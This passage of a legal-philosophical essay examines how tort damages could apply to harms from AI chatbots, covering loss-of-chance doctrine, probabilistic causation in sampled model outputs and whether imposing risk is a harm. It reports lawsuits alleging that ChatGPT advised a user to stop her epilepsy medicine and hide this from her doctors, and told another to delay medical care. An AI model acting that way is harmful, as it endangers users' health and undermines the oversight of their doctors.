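Another legal scholar, Mark Geistfeld, defends the doctrine without relaxing the standard of proof. He argues that doctors owe competent treatment to very ill patients too, and that this duty would be empty if the illness always excused the negligence. In his view, a doctor can't use the illness to escape liability, but the court can consider it when setting damages. Pressman replies that the duty looks empty only if we consider patients with poor odds separately, since patients in general often do win damages. Geistfeld's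 argument would help a chatbot user only if a court first found that the company owed her a duty like a doctor's.

### Subtraction and ratio

The two descriptions of the loss lead to different awards. Let B be the risk of the bad outcome without the negligence, C the risk with it, and D the full damages. Under the subtraction method, the claimant receives (C − B) × D. Under the ratio method, she receives (C − B)/C × D. Here (C − B)/C is the excess fraction, which equals the probability of causation if the negligence never helped anyone and there is no confounding.

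In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a Washington case, a late diagnosis of lung cancer raised a patient's risk of death from 61 to 75 percent. Of 100 such patients, 61 would die even with a prompt diagnosis, 14 more would die because of the delay, and 25 would survive. Subtracting one risk from the other gives the family of a patient who died 14 percent of full damages. The family would get 14/75, or about 19 percent, if damages were based on the ratio of deaths caused by the delay to all deaths.

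Simons argues for the ratio because we already know the patient died. He was one of the 75 who died, and the delay killed 14 of them. Subtraction divides the 14 by all 100 patients, as if he might have survived. The table gives the results of both methods for two other cases and for a hypothetical example from Simons.

| Case | Risk without negligence | Risk with negligence | Subtraction | Ratio |
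|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Herskovits* | 61% | 75% | 14% | 19% |
| *Renzi v. Paredes* (2008) | 42% | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| *Matsuyama* | 62.5% | 95–100% | 32.5–37.5% | 34–37.5% |
| Simons's example | 30% | 45% | 15% | 33% |

The two methods give nearly the same result in *Matsuyama* because hardly any such patients survive the negligence. The results diverge as death becomes less common. With full damages of $1 million, the family in Simons's example would get $150,000 by subtraction and $333,333 by the ratio.

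The delay in *Herskovits* causes 14 deaths per 100 patients, which is a loss of 14 D. Under the ratio method, each of the 75 families receives 14/75 of D, for a total of 14 D, which equals the loss. Under subtraction, each family receives 0.14 D, for a total of only 10.5 D. The total would reach 14 D if the 25 survivors also received 0.14 D each, but courts generally don't award survivors damages for a risk they escaped.

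Almost all courts that award partial damages nevertheless use subtraction, and the American Law Institute's draft follows them. Simons found no case in which a court explicitly compared the two methods, and he suspects that judges haven't realised there is an alternative. Subtraction makes sense if the lost chance is itself the injury, because the size of that chance doesn't change when the patient later dies. But survivors would then have the same claim as the families of the dead, which few courts would accept. Pressman also prefers the ratio method.

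A few courts have used a third method, which subtracts the patient's original risk of death from 100 percent because the patient did die. In *Herskovits* this would give 39 percent. This method makes the doctor liable as though the delay had made death certain, even though a quarter of such patients survived despite the delay.

### What the company would pay

For the advice model, if full damages for an injury are $1 million, each injured user receives $250,000 under the ratio method. Under subtraction, she receives $100, because the model raised her risk by only 10 in 100,000.

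The next table shows the company's total payments, assuming that every eligible user claims and that the model never prevents an injury. The last column is for a more dangerous model, with a relative risk of 2.5. Each year 7,500 of its users are injured, of whom 3,000 would have been injured anyway.

| Rule | Advice model: 1,000 injuries added | More dangerous model: 4,500 injuries added |
|---|---|---|
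| More likely than not | 0 | 7,500 D |
| Ratio, paid to injured users | 1,000 D | 4,500 D |
| Subtraction, paid to injured users | 0.4 D | 3.4 D |
| Subtraction, paid to all 10 million users | 1,000 D | 4,500 D |

Under the ratio, the company pays for exactly the harm it added in both cases. Under subtraction, it does so only if people who were never injured can also claim. Otherwise it pays almost nothing, even for the more dangerous model. A court that extended the doctrine from cancer patients to users of a mass-market product, but kept the usual subtraction formula, would therefore achieve very little.

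Damages under the ordinary rule are too low for the first model and too high for the second. The rule also gives the company poor incentives. If the relative risk were 1.9, the company would owe nothing, so making the model safer would save it no money. If the relative risk rose from 1.99 to 2.01, the model would injure only 60 more people, but damages would rise from nothing to 6,030 D.

Simons argues that partial damages are most needed where the same odds keep recurring, because the ordinary rule then creates a "pocket of legal immunity". A doctor may see only a few patients with similar odds, but an AI company exposes millions of people to much the same risk, so the immunity could cover nearly all the harm its product causes.

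The ratio still depends on the comparator. If the alleged wrong is failing to build the feasible safer design, which would have led to 3,600 injuries, each of the 4,000 claimants gets 0.10 D and the company pays 400 D in total.

### Avoidable and inevitable injuries

Gentry's *Damned Causation* also supports the ratio as a starting point, but she thinks courts rely too heavily on general statistics. She sorts injured people into an avoidable class, who would have escaped injury without the negligence, and an inevitable class, who would have been injured anyway. Her "attributable risk rate" is the avoidable class's share of all the injured. In *Herskovits*, 14 deaths per 100 patients are avoidable and 61 are inevitable, which gives 14/75 again.

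Gentry objects to using any fixed threshold for this rate to keep a case from a jury. She cites research in which a 1 percent increase in speed raised the chance of a crash by 2 percent. On those figures, a driver going 90 miles an hour in a 70 zone has raised the risk by about 57 percent, so the attributable risk rate is about 36 percent. If courts required a doubled risk, a jury could not blame a crash on his speed unless he had been going 105, which most people would find absurd.

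Simons offers an explanation in the online law journal Jotwell, in a review of her article. A driver who speeds and then crashes may well have been inattentive or too close to the car ahead, and a statistic about speed alone leaves this out. An injury rate for all users of an AI model similarly leaves out what the model told a particular user.

Gentry would have courts first adjust the rate for the claimant's age, medical history and other characteristics. They would then ask whether evidence from after the injury can help show which class she belongs to. For example, a tumour that grew unusually slowly might suggest that earlier treatment would have worked. Gentry calls an injury "distinguishable" if we would expect it to leave such evidence.

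Personalising the rate can change the company's total bill. In the earlier clinic example, the model reduced injuries among users near a clinic but raised them from 500 to 3,000 among the rest. Under a single rate, each of the 4,000 injured users gets 0.25 D, for a total of 1,000 D. Under separate rates, injured users near a clinic get nothing and the others get five-sixths of D each, for a total of 2,500 D. The company then pays for 2,500 injuries, the fewest the model could have caused, and gets no credit for the 1,500 it prevented among users near a clinic.

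Simons worries that so much refinement would make trials expensive and leave experts unable to offer plausible percentages. Juries might then have to choose between full damages and nothing, which the doctrine was supposed to prevent. Gentry endorses proportional damages for indistinguishable injuries, but doubts that juries can calculate them reliably for distinguishable ones. Logs would make many chatbot injuries distinguishable, so her approach could make partial damages rare in the cases discussed here.

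That would be a good result when a log settles the matter, as it did for the user who cancelled her trip to the hospital and should receive full damages. It would be worse for a user whose log raises the probability of causation only from 0.25 to 0.40, because an all-or-nothing rule would still give her nothing even though her case is considerably stronger.

### Which courts accept the doctrine

A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 American states had adopted some version of the doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had deferred a decision and five had not addressed it. Two of those five have since ruled. In 2020, North Carolina's supreme court left the question to the legislature, and Hawaii's decided that its existing causation test made the doctrine unnecessary. Maryland's highest court reaffirmed its rejection of the doctrine in 2022.

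Opponents fear that the doctrine could spread to every case with doubtful causation. A Nebraska court rejected the doctrine for this reason in *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants* (2017). Negligence had raised a woman's risk of her cancer returning from 30 to 75 percent, but it had not returned by the time of the ruling, and she received no damages. Pressman thinks the court misunderstood the problem, because the risk had more than doubled. If the cancer had returned, the negligence would more likely than not have caused it, and she wouldn't have needed the doctrine.

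Florida's supreme court objected on grounds of fairness in *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984). It accepted that the ordinary rule might seem unfair to some patients, but thought it would be more obviously unjust to make doctors pay for a death they had probably not caused.

England also refuses the doctrine in medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. The delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him three to two because he probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Lord Hoffmann thought Parliament should decide whether to make so large a change, given its consequences for insurers and the National Health Service.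 Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 60 percent chance of recovery but not one who loses a 40 percent chance.

Gregg was still alive when the Lords ruled, so they could not have used the ratio, which applies only once the bad outcome has happened. Subtraction would have given him 17 percent. His case shows why judges who want to help a living patient may prefer to treat the lost chance itself as the injury.

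### Pressman's proposal for all torts

Pressman proposes two reforms that would have courts award partial damages throughout tort law. The first, which he calls Expansion, would apply the loss-of-chance doctrine outside medical malpractice, especially in cases involving toxic substances and defective products. The second, Symmetry, would reduce damages for claimants who now recover in full, to account for the chance that they would have been injured anyway.

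He argues that courts treat similar cases inconsistently. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle* (1986), a contraceptive device raised the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3 percent to between 3.9 and 5.7 percent, and the claimant received nothing. Her relative risk was 1.3 to 1.9, and the low end is almost the same as the advice model's. Under the ratio, she would have received 23 to 47 percent of her damages. In *Manko*, the swine flu vaccine case, the vaccine multiplied the risk by 3.396 and the claimant received full damages. Under the ratio, he would have received 71 percent.

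The two reforms work best together. If courts adopted only Expansion, a company would pay for exactly the harm it added when the relative risk was 2 or less, but for more than that when the relative risk was higher. The company behind the more dangerous model above would still pay 7,500 D for 4,500 D of harm. Pressman doesn't claim to know whether adopting both would raise or lower total payments to claimants.

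Pressman responds to the objection that the doctrine has no natural limit by arguing that it doesn't need one. If fairness and deterrence justify partial damages when a doctor misses a cancer, they also justify them when a manufacturer sells a dangerous device. Critics also fear that people would sue over every risk. Under his proposal, claimants must still have suffered the injury, because the damages are for harm the defendant may have caused, not for the risk itself. He adds that a system based on risk alone would be hard to run because people often don't know they have been exposed to a risk.

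A more practical worry is that every trial would turn into an argument about percentages. Pressman would let courts keep familiar presumptions and treat some probabilities as zero or one unless a party produced contrary evidence. He also proposes that courts decide case by case whether the evidence is too speculative for partial damages. These proposals answer much of the worry about ordinary accidents, where nobody seriously doubts that the crash broke the passenger's leg. They help less with AI models, because companies hold most of the data and could benefit from leaving the probabilities speculative. Courts would need some way to stop a company from defeating claims by not collecting that data.

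Partial damages also produce a larger total error across individual cases. Under the ordinary rule, the advice model's 1,000 real victims each receive D too little, for a total error of 1,000 D. Under the ratio, those victims each receive 0.75 D too little and the other 3,000 injured users each receive 0.25 D too much. Each group's errors add up to 750 D, for a total of 1,500 D. Someone who thinks courts should get as close as possible to what each person deserves could therefore defend the ordinary rule.

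But all the errors under the ordinary rule favour the company, and the victims get nothing. Under the ratio, the errors cancel out in the company's total bill, which is what affects its decisions about safety. Simons calls partial payment to every possible victim the second-best solution when nobody can identify the real victims. This is a strong argument for Expansion when there are thousands of similar claims about a single product.

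The case for Symmetry is weaker. A claimant with a 60 percent probability of causation would lose 40 percent of her damages, although the company's negligence helped create the doubt. One could reasonably say that the company should pay her full damages once she has met the ordinary standard. But companies with dangerous products would then pay for more harm than they caused, which might discourage them from releasing products that also do a lot of good.

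### Two suits over medical advice

Two of the 2026 suits against OpenAI resemble malpractice cases closely enough to test the doctrine. Scott Winters, the former Florida pastor, sued in San Francisco on July 22, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His complaint alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), the chatbot told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says ChatGPT wrongly attributed serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism to something else for six weeks. He survived, but says he lost his job and his home.

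The second is the epilepsy suit described earlier, over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer, in Seattle in February 2026. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents say that, following a schedule from ChatGPT, she reduced her anti-seizure medicine, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams a day to zero. The chatbot also allegedly advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

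Both suits are in California. Pressman's list of 24 states does not include California or Florida, where Winters comes from, but it does include Washington, since that state decided *Herskovits*. The court may therefore have to choose which state's law governs Wan's death before deciding whether the doctrine is available.

Even in Washington, her parents would have to persuade a court that a doctrine developed for doctors also applies to a software company. Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation, and his lawyers want chatbots to meet the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a doctor. If the lawyers succeed on this point, they will also have a better argument for partial damages; otherwise they will need something like Pressman's Expansion.

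In Winters's case, a court would need to estimate three probabilities: that he would have seen a doctor promptly if ChatGPT had advised it, that the doctor would have recognised the problem, and that treatment would then have prevented the massive embolism. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to a probability of causation of about 0.45. He would get nothing under the ordinary rule and 45 percent of his damages under the ratio. But if the court treated the missing advice like a missing product warning, it might presume that he would have followed the advice. That would make the first probability 1 and raise the probability of causation to 0.56, enough for full damages.

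Medical experts could estimate the second and third probabilities. In cancer cases they use survival rates for tumours found at different stages. Here they would need outcomes for patients with symptoms like his, grouped by how long the patients waited for treatment. These figures can mislead if the sickest patients seek help soonest. The first probability is about one man's behaviour, so it can't be found in a clinical study. The best evidence would be his own messages, or OpenAI's records of what similar users did when the chatbot told them to see a doctor.

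Loss of chance may also be the wrong description of Winters's injury. Simons excludes cases in which negligence makes an existing condition worse, because the illness and the negligence both contribute to the harm. If Winters already had a small clot and the delay let it grow, the court should compare how ill he became with how ill he would have been after prompt treatment. He could recover for the difference without proving that he would have avoided an embolism.

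In Wan's case, the court would need to know her risk of sudden death after stopping the medicine and her risk if she had continued. Suppose these were 4 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the relevant period. If she would certainly have continued without ChatGPT, the probability of causation is 0.75, and her parents would receive full damages under the ordinary rule. If full damages were $1 million, they would receive $750,000 under the ratio method, which multiplies damages by that probability, and $3,000 under subtraction, which multiplies them by the difference between the two risks. If there was an even chance that she would have stopped anyway with the same risk, the probability of causation falls to about 0.38, and her parents could recover damages only under the lost-chance doctrine.

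The court could estimate the two risks from clinical research on people who stop anti-seizure medicine, but it would need figures for people with her type of epilepsy and history of seizures. Her messages may show whether she had already decided to stop. If she had told her doctors about her plan, they might have persuaded her to continue or supervised a safer reduction. The alleged advice to hide the plan from them could therefore have raised her risk even if she was determined to stop.

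## Whether creating a risk is itself a harm

In loss-of-chance cases, courts usually assume that proper care either would or would not have saved the patient, and that nobody can find out which. With language models, the random sampling described earlier may mean there is no fact about whether another design would have spared an injured user. If so, we have to ask what the company is responsible for, and whether raising people's risk is enough to make it responsible.

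### Chancy causation

In *Chancy Causation in Tort* (2022), the law professor Alexandra Lahav discusses causes that only change the chance of an injury. Her example is a man who develops cancer after heavy exposure to a herbicide associated with that cancer. The herbicide may or may not have caused it. According to Schachtman, who strongly disagrees with her, Lahav thinks such causes don't fit the but-for test, so a court that decides the man's case makes a "normative decision" about who should pay.

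Schachtman replies in *Professor Lahav’s Radically Misguided Treatment of Chancy Tort Causation* that courts can restate the but-for test in terms of rates. He imagines a group of smokers who develop 500 lung cancers in a year, where otherwise identical non-smokers would develop 100. We can picture an urn with 100 white balls for the expected cases and 400 red balls for the excess. A ball drawn at random has an 80 percent chance of being red, and he considers this as factual as a coin's 50 percent chance of landing heads. The urn for the advice model would hold 3,000 white balls and 1,000 red ones.

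Schachtman is right that a change in the rate is a fact, and that Lahav sometimes calls causation chancy merely because studies conflict, which is ordinary uncertainty about evidence. But his urn analogy assumes that every ball already has a colour, even if we can't see it. If there is no fact about whether a user would have escaped injury, her ball has no colour, and the 25 percent describes only the group. A court could still hold the company responsible for 1,000 extra injuries. Dividing the money among the 4,000 people would then be a question of fairness, as Lahav says, because no evidence about any one of them could show that the division was wrong.

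### What it means to say a model would have answered differently

Suppose we want to know how the advice model would have replied if a user had mentioned her heart condition. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can find out by sending the altered message. If the model draws its words truly at random, the reply she actually received is no evidence of how the model would have replied to a different message, so the answer is the whole range of replies to the altered message, with their probabilities.

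Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, instead hold the randomness fixed. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), their software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. It saves the random number generator's state so that it can reuse the same numbers after someone changes the text. They had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who ends up alone and full of regret, and then changed her name to Maeve. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original numbers, it began the same way but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. If nobody saved the numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer numbers that would have produced the original text.

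However, reusing the random numbers doesn't reveal a hidden fact about what a different model would have done. Suppose again that an injured user had a 40 in 100,000 chance of receiving a dangerous reply, and that another design would have lowered the chance to 30 in 100,000. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the actual model gives the dangerous reply if the number is below 0.0004. The other design could use the same number in several ways.

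| When the other design gives the dangerous reply | Chance that it would have spared her |
|---|---|
| The same number is below 0.0003 | 25% |
| The same number is above 0.9997 | 100% |
| A fresh number is below 0.0003 | 99.97% |

All three versions give the dangerous reply to 30 in 100,000 users, so we couldn't determine from any record of their outputs which figure is correct. Beckers has a similar example in which the same output probabilities are consistent with a counterfactual probability of either zero or one. We could look up how the real software makes its draws, but the answer might depend on trivial details. If the software takes its starting value from the clock, for example, the other design might have spared the user the dangerous reply on Tuesday but not on Wednesday.

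The figure for a fresh number is also a poor basis for damages. Even a design just as dangerous as the actual model would almost certainly not have harmed this user, because its dangerous replies would have gone mostly to other people. A court that relied on this figure would make the company pay for all 4,000 injuries, although its choice of design added only 1,000. Beckers applies the method only to changed messages and leaves changes to the model for later work.

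Reusing the same random numbers can preserve a reply's wording without preserving its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When it meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes the model more likely to pick option 2 again, even though that choice would now be reckless rather than cautious. Pona and colleagues therefore classify the meaning of the original action and look for actions with a similar meaning in the new situation.

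### What replaying a conversation can settle

Replaying the same conversation many times shows how likely each reply was. Suppose the model gives the dangerous reply in 500 of 1,000 runs and a safer design gives it in 5. When a user has received the dangerous reply, the chance that the safer design would have avoided it is at least 99 percent, however we match the random draws. If the counts are 400 and 300, the chance could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent, and more runs would only measure the two rates more precisely. Replays are therefore most useful when the safer design almost never gives the dangerous reply.

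In a long conversation, we may also want to know which reply mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) studies this question for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Shah's program regenerates one step, lets the agent continue and measures how often the result is still bad. But regenerating an early step also regenerates everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. Shah therefore looks for the last step where regenerating significantly improves the outcome. In a chat about chest pain, this might be the reply just before the user cancelled her trip to the hospital.

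The user is harder to replay than the model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes software that can record the model's random draws but has to infer the hidden influences on its surroundings. In a chat, those surroundings include the user, so once a replayed reply differs from the original, somebody has to guess what she would have written next. Replaying the model can also be difficult in practice. Shah notes that the outputs of models on shared servers can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness, and a company that has deleted an old model can't replay it at all.

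### The argument that risk is a harm

If no fact determines who would have escaped injury, we could say instead that the company harmed everyone whose risk it raised. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defended the idea behind this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). As Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, presents it, the argument runs as follows:

1. To harm someone is to set back one of her legitimate interests.
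2. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want.
3. Imposing an unwanted risk sets back that interest, even if no injury follows.
4. Imposing an unwanted risk is therefore a harm, even if no injury follows.

Most people in this debate accept the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm. Finkelstein supports the rest of the argument by claiming that, other things being equal, we prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that frustrating this preference makes us worse off. The main question is whether we have an interest in avoiding the risk itself, separate from our interest in avoiding the injury. Someone who cares only about not getting cancer seems to have lost nothing if she never gets it.

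John Oberdiek gives a different reason, based on autonomy. We need enough acceptable options to direct our own lives, and a risk can make an option unsafe. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam loses the option of walking there safely, even if he never goes near it.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, doubts that autonomy explains the worst cases. If someone shoots at a person in a coma and misses, the victim loses no option she could have used. Placani appeals to dignity instead, arguing that the shooter harms the victim by treating her as a target. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd objects that defining risk as a harm is circular because a risk is always a risk of some harm. Placani replies that there are two different harms, the disrespect of exposing someone to danger and the physical injury that may follow.

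Placani's argument covers only people who raise a risk intentionally, without consent and with the aim of causing harm. She allows that negligence might also violate someone's dignity but doesn't work out when. Her argument would therefore apply to someone who built a chatbot to injure people, but it gives much less support to a claim against a careless company.

### Perry's view and the replies to it

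The legal philosopher Stephen Perry holds that imposing a risk may be wrong but can't itself be a harm. A student essay in *Lex Loci 2013* summarises one of his arguments. In a deterministic world, someone with complete information would know from the start whether an exposure would injure a given person. If it wouldn't, the exposure doesn't set back the person's health, and the risk reflects only our ignorance. Finkelstein answers that this argument matters only if injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

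Rowe makes a similar argument with a machine that spins 20 lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. Adam doesn't know about the machine. Suppose a perfect predictor tells Adam's guardian that another ball will come up. The guardian would have no reason to pay to remove the risk, yet if the risk itself harmed Adam, removing it would be worth paying something.

Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that we should understand a risk as the best possible judgement given all the relevant facts. If a perfect predictor could have known that the gun wouldn't fire, Adam was never at risk. If nobody could have known, he was at risk, and this could set back his interest in safety whether or not he knew about the risk, just as dangerously hot weather can make a run unsafe for someone who hasn't checked the temperature.

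This reply has an odd consequence for language models. Someone who knew the random seed and everything else about the software's operation could predict its output. If we include those facts when assessing risk, a user who received safe advice never faced a risk from the random sampling. If we leave them out, she did, but whether the company harmed her then depends on which facts we decided to ignore.

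### A user who never knew

Suppose a woman asks the advice model about chest pain, receives sound advice and stays well. The model raised her risk that year by 1 in 10,000, but she never finds out. On Finkelstein's view, the company harmed her if she would not have wanted the risk. On Oberdiek's view, it is less clear whether the company harmed her, because she may still have had enough safe options, such as calling a doctor. On Perry's view, the company didn't harm her, although it may have wronged her.

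Her risk also depends on which group we put her in. In the earlier clinic example, if she lives near a clinic, the model raised her risk when we count her as a typical user but lowered it when we count her as a resident of her area. It seems strange that the company could harm or benefit her depending on how a statistician sorted the data. Adler (2003) similarly argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk in this statistical sense shouldn't be a tort or a crime.

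If every added risk is a harm, we also harm one another constantly. A careful driver harms each pedestrian she passes, and someone who goes out with a cold harms everyone on the bus. Finkelstein's supporters could accept these as real but tiny harms, or say that people consent to ordinary risks in return for being able to impose them. Placani counts only non-trivial increases in risk as harms, and notes that communities differ on what is trivial. But this threshold might exclude an added risk of 1 in 10,000, even though the advice model injures 1,000 more people.

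A company that paid for both the added risk and the resulting injuries would also pay for the same damage twice, because compensating all 10 million users for their added risk would cost as much as full damages for the 1,000 added injuries.

It seems more plausible that the company wronged the woman without harming her. That wrong would still give regulators a reason to stop the company before anyone gets hurt. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen, 2022) argues that risk is harmful in few cases, if any, so its moral importance must come from something else. If the woman had learned of the danger, worrying about it could have harmed her, but *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) distinguishes such effects from the claim that risk is harmful in itself.

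Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, calls the no-harm position dominant but argues that unwanted risk can harm people. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's proposal that people should be liable for the risks they impose on others. On that theory, the company could owe the woman something even if it never harmed her.

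### Effects too small to notice

A model that slightly shifts millions of opinions raises a different problem, because each effect may be too small to matter on its own. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times. No single press makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit then imagines that each torturer instead presses a button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

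Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that when many acts together cause noticeable harm, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. A torture victim would report feeling worse after a thousand presses of a button than after none, so if we asked him how he felt after each press, his answer would have to change at least once. No torturer knows whether his own press will change the answer, so the expected harm gives each of them a reason to stop.

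Julia Nefsky disagrees in her 2011 reply to Kagan, arguing that the boundary between "no worse" and "worse" is vague, so a victim's answer could change from one press to the next without any noticeable change in his pain. She also points out that even if there is a threshold, someone may have good reason to think her act is nowhere near it. In later work, she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided the outcome is still undecided and could fail to happen partly because too few people act.

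In the earlier vaccine example, if each of the 10 million readers becomes 0.1 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated, we would expect 10,000 fewer vaccinations. Kagan's approach works well here, because people either get the vaccine or don't, and a slight shift in attitude will change some of their decisions. It works less well if the model makes public debate slightly more hostile, since there may be no point at which one more rude comment makes the debate noticeably worse.

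A company that shifts 10 million opinions resembles the torturer who presses the button a thousand times for a single victim more than it resembles one harmless torturer, because it makes all the small changes itself. It can't excuse the 10,000 missed vaccinations by pointing out how little it affected each reader. Parfit's puzzle applies more directly to many companies that each shift opinion slightly, or to a reader who skips the vaccine because they think one person makes no difference.

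A reader whose attitude toward a vaccine shifts but who still gets it can complain at most that the model influenced her without her knowledge. People who catch the disease have a stronger complaint, even if they never used the model.

### Lawsuits without an injury

Courts sometimes impose liability for creating a risk when the claimant is already ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held the employers liable because each had increased the risk. In *Rethinking Ends and Means in Mass Tort*, Cassels and Jones want courts to extend this approach to mass claims. But they point out that most of the judges avoided deciding what to do when there is also a background risk unrelated to anyone's wrongdoing. The advice model's 3,000 baseline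 injuries raise the same problem.

Claimants who aren't ill face a harder task. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge the usual rule that negligence alone isn't enough for liability. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that being exposed to a risk doesn't set back a person's interests, and that compensating people for it would be neither useful nor just. Scheuerman describes American courts as "intractably divided" over such suits, a division that encourages claimants to look for a sympathetic court.

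One compromise is to pay for medical monitoring, meaning tests that could detect a disease early. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker had regularly been covered in asbestos dust but had no symptoms. The US Supreme Court refused to award him a lump sum for future check-ups under the federal law on railway injuries, partly because tens of millions of people might have similar claims. But in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), California's supreme court allowed monitoring costs for people whose water contained toxic waste. Claimants in California must show that their exposure makes monitoring reasonably necessary, and courts consider how much the risk has risen and whether early detection would help.

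Claims for medical monitoring suit exposure to a carcinogen better than most bad advice. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, but someone who ignored a chatbot's dangerous reply usually faces no further risk from it. A monitoring claim would make more sense for a user who followed a chatbot's advice to take large doses of a supplement and now needs tests for liver damage. She would be asking for the cost of the tests, so she wouldn't have to prove that the risk itself had harmed her.

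In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited claims over unrealised risk more generally. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. During the period in question, it sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. By five votes to four, the court held that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court for the false alerts. For the other 6,332, the risk that a business would see the alert had not materialised.

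The court compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which would normally be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". It accepted that a sufficiently imminent risk can justify an order to prevent future harm. It left open whether distress at learning of a risk could support a claim for damages, but these people hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts.

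The uninjured users of the advice model also probably couldn't seek damages in federal court for the added risk alone, even if Congress passed a law entitling them to a fixed payment. Those who still relied on the model might ask a federal court to order a safer design if they could show that the danger to them was imminent, but that would be difficult with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so they could hear claims for damages where state law allows them.

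## Dividing responsibility among models, companies and users

In the examples so far, a single company's model added all the harm. But an injured person may have asked two chatbots the same question, used an app that one company built on another company's model, or been hurt because someone else misused a model's output. Even if we know how many injuries AI added, we still have to decide how much each party should pay.

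Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, sorts cases of uncertain causation by whether we know that the claimant is a victim of somebody's wrongdoing and whether we know that the defendant wrongfully injured somebody. The table gives a hypothetical AI example for each of his four categories, and in every example the companies were negligent.

| What is uncertain | Is the claimant a victim of wrongdoing? | Did the defendant injure somebody? | AI example |
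|---|---|---|---|
| Which defendant caused the injury | Yes | Not proven | One of two chatbots told a user to stop her medicine, but no log shows which |
| Which claimants the defendant injured | Not proven | Yes | The advice model has 4,000 injured users, of whom 3,000 would have been injured anyway |
| Who injured whom in a closed group | Yes | Yes | Several chatbots recommend the same poisonous supplement to thousands of people, who can't say which one they asked |
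| Whether wrongdoing caused any injury | Not proven | Not proven | A man with bipolar disorder has a crisis after using a chatbot, and no study shows that it raises the rate |

The standard example of the first category is two hunters who carelessly fire towards a bystander. One bullet hits him, and the chance that it came from each hunter is exactly one half, so under the ordinary standard of proof he would recover nothing. American and Canadian courts therefore shift the burden of proof, so a hunter who can't show that the bullet wasn't his is liable for the whole injury. Oliphant finds the reasons for this very strong, because the bystander is certainly a victim and only people who acted wrongfully have to pay.

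He thinks the reasons are weaker when a defendant has added to a background risk, because many claimants would have been injured anyway. He would allow only proportional damages in those cases. If all 4,000 injured users of the advice model received full damages, the company would pay for four times the harm it added.

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), one of the suits over DES pills from an unknown maker, belongs to the third category. California's supreme court let the injured women sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each company had to pay a share of a woman's damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills.

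Suppose DES injured 1,000 women and one company sold 30 percent of the pills. If all the pills were equally dangerous, the company injured about 300 women. Nobody knows which 300, but if the company pays 30 percent of every woman's damages, it pays the same total as if it had fully compensated those 300. The method works because the pills were interchangeable, so sales are a good measure of harm. Also, almost none of the injuries would have happened without DES, and the women had no way of identifying whose pills had injured them.

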